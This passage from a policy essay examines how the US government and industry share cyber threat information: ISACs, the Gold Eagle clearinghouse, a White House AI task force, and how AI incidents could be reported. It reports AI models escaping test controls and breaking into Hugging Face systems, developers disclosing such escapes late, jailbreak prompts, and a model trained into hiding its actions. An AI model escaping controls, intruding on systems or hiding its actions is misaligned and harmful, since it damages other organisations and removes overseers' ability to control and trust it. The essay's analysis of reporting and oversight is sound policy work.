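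A large collection of unpatched flaws would also attract spies and criminals. The danger is greater than at an ordinary ISAC, where many of the secrets concern past attacks. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by deleting technical details once the maintainer has them, though its engineers would then have less to study.

Alex Stamos, a security executive, thinks the private sector is already doing the job well. The Linux Foundation runs a program called Akrites with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, Chainguard's Athena has backers such as Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, and IBM and Red Hat have started Lightwell. Stamos would rather rebuild CISA than put a new system under the Treasury, and Moussouris said the Treasury lacked the necessary relationships with researchers. Both criticisms seem fair, because banks are only one group of users and the Treasury's long relationship with FS-ISAC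 gives it little experience with volunteer programmers.

CISA responded in an August 14 fact sheet that it helps run Gold Eagle and expects the program to make essential software safer. This partly answers the question of expertise but not the question of duplication. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security official, raised the question of whether companies will contribute what they find, which is the basic worry about any voluntary program. Anthropic has said it will take part, but the administration did not name the participants at the launch.

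The first months also produced little evidence of results. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) reported that the clearinghouse had begun to receive and prioritize flaws, but gave no numbers. A month later, the clearinghouse's value was still unclear. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline immediately, so that someone could later judge whether patching had become faster. The baseline could be the time from the report of a flaw to the release of a patch, and from release to installation.

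### What is left for the ISACs

The White House did not mention ISACs when it announced Gold Eagle, and they do not appear to have a formal role in it. WaterISAC told water utilities about the launch two days later in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), as ISACs already do with other federal announcements.

Leaving the ISACs out seems like a missed opportunity. Gold Eagle's engineers may know that a library is dangerous, but a water utility needs to know whether its pump controller contains that library and whether it can install the patch without cutting off the water. WaterISAC could explain to its members what the warning means for their equipment and tell Gold Eagle which patches they could not install. E-ISAC could do the same for power companies with similar controllers.

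ISACs would not solve the shortage of staff at small utilities. In the June order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate. A pilot with OpenAI is testing something similar for state and local governments. If those tools can safely install patches as well as find flaws, they may help a small town more than either an ISAC or a clearinghouse would.

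### The White House task force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Scott Kupor; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael, who oversees technology at the Defense Department. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the group will coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups.

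The White House's AI task force did not include CISA. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported experts' concern that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without the agency. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has a role, but his office lacks CISA's daily contact with utilities and ISACs. If the task force asks a water system to report an AI-powered attack, it will need to explain why the report should not go to CISA, which already takes such reports.

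The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the members commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks. The study will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of AI models.

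Michael is to build a system through which developers give the government early warning of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. The leaders told companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. This threat is about as vague as the threat of regulation in Clinton's 1998 directive.

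The pressure on developers came from a series of incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and other developers later disclosed more escapes, often weeks or months after they happened. According to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), they disclosed some only after independent researchers had found them.

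At its November 12 meeting, the task force discussed national standards for reporting these incidents and ways to encourage infrastructure companies to describe AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. Those companies have less reason to trust assurances of legal protection because DHS left liability protections out of ANCHOR-CI, its new system for private meetings with industry. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) noted that the discussion had produced no adopted rule or new legal protection.

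Companies would also have trouble identifying AI-powered attacks to report. A bank can see that someone used a stolen password, but usually can't tell whether a person or an AI agent typed it. If companies report only the attacks they are sure involved AI, the government will miss most AI-powered attacks. It would do better to collect reports of all serious attacks and ask about signs of AI, such as hundreds of coordinated attempts within seconds.

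### AI as a seventeenth sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. The sector would include developers, their models, data centers and specialized chips. According to Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, the group argues that companies and public services depend on a few models, so one successful attack could disrupt many sectors at once.

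Designation would give AI companies a regular federal contact and better access to government intelligence and free services. A sector coordinating council could also choose an ISAC, but neither the council nor the ISAC requires designation. The space industry, for example, founded its own center without it. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, thought the government might eventually cover advanced models through an existing sector, such as information technology. He also predicted that agencies would fight over who leads, since the Treasury and the Commerce Department have become more prominent in AI policy.

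The proposed sector may be too broad for one center. Chip manufacturers worry about earthquakes and stolen designs, AI developers worry about hackers copying their models, and data center operators have much in common with other large users of electricity. Sector status might help the government set priorities, but these companies would still need different warnings.

### Six rivals in one room

In September 2026, six developers joined the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that Trump has called "morally binding." *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards.

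Some conditions that help ISACs also hold for these companies. Hackers may try the same methods on several developers, and developers can learn from each other's failed safeguards. The companies are large and have capable security teams. They also sell similar products, which makes sharing more beneficial in Gal-Or and Ghose's model.

Anonymity would be much harder to provide. At FS-ISAC, an anonymous report could come from any of more than 5,000 members. In a group of six, each recipient would have a one-in-five chance of guessing the source without reading the report. A detail such as the size of the model or the date of a test might identify the source. Developers would probably have to accept that the other members will know who is reporting, and agree not to use the information in advertising or lobbying.

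On the other hand, free-riding is easier to notice in a small group. A leading developer that tests powerful models every week and never reports a problem would look suspicious. But if the others expelled it, they would lose one of their few sources of information.

Rivalry also discourages sharing more when a report reveals what a company has built. A bank can share a hostile internet address without describing its next product, but a developer that explains how its model escaped a test may reveal new abilities or training methods. The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption also would not clearly protect six developers that agreed to delay their next models because of a biological danger.

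A self-regulatory organization could make members report, but like NERC, it would have to keep what they share from its enforcement staff. That separation is harder to maintain among a few dozen employees than in a large organization. Putting the information-sharing group in a separate body would be safer.

### Whether dangerous behavior can travel like an indicator

A recipient's software can act on some information about AI as readily as on a hostile internet address, but much of it needs a person to interpret it:

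| What a developer learns | Can a recipient's software use it directly? | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| The address of a server that an escaped agent is using | Yes | Companies the agent might attack |
| The accounts a criminal used to misuse a model | Sometimes, until the criminal opens new ones | Other developers |
| A prompt that gets around a model's safeguards | Sometimes, but rewording may defeat a filter | Other developers |
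| A flaw in widely used software | Seldom, because someone has to fix it | The maintainers, then users |
| A training method that led a model to hide its actions | No | Other developers and safety researchers |

After the Hugging Face attack, other possible targets most urgently needed technical details, such as the servers and login credentials the agents had used. Existing ISACs could have shared these within minutes. Other developers needed to know how the test's controls failed, what tools the models had and whether anyone noticed warning signs, which would take longer to explain. They would then have to repeat parts of the test on their own models, because a safeguard that fails on one model may work on another.

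Sharing some of this information can itself cause harm. Attackers lose the use of a hostile address when a bank publishes it, but a developer that publishes a prompt for producing weapon instructions lets anyone try it. Even if the prompt is shared under a RED label, a single leak could do far more harm than the leak of a bank's report.

The 2015 Act's legal protection covers reports of threats to computer systems and the information on them. It probably applies to a report about an agent that broke into another company's network, but not to a report that a model gave dangerous biological advice, unless that report also describes a cyber threat. Congress could extend the protection to a defined set of AI incidents, but a broad definition might let developers shield ordinary product defects from lawsuits.

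Developers could send two reports after a serious incident. The first would give ISACs indicators within hours, and the second would explain the causes to other developers and to officials who can act on them. The government could then publish the dates on which each company discovered an incident and told someone about it, without technical details. These dates would show whether developers still wait weeks or months to disclose their models' escapes, but not whether the reports made anyone safer.
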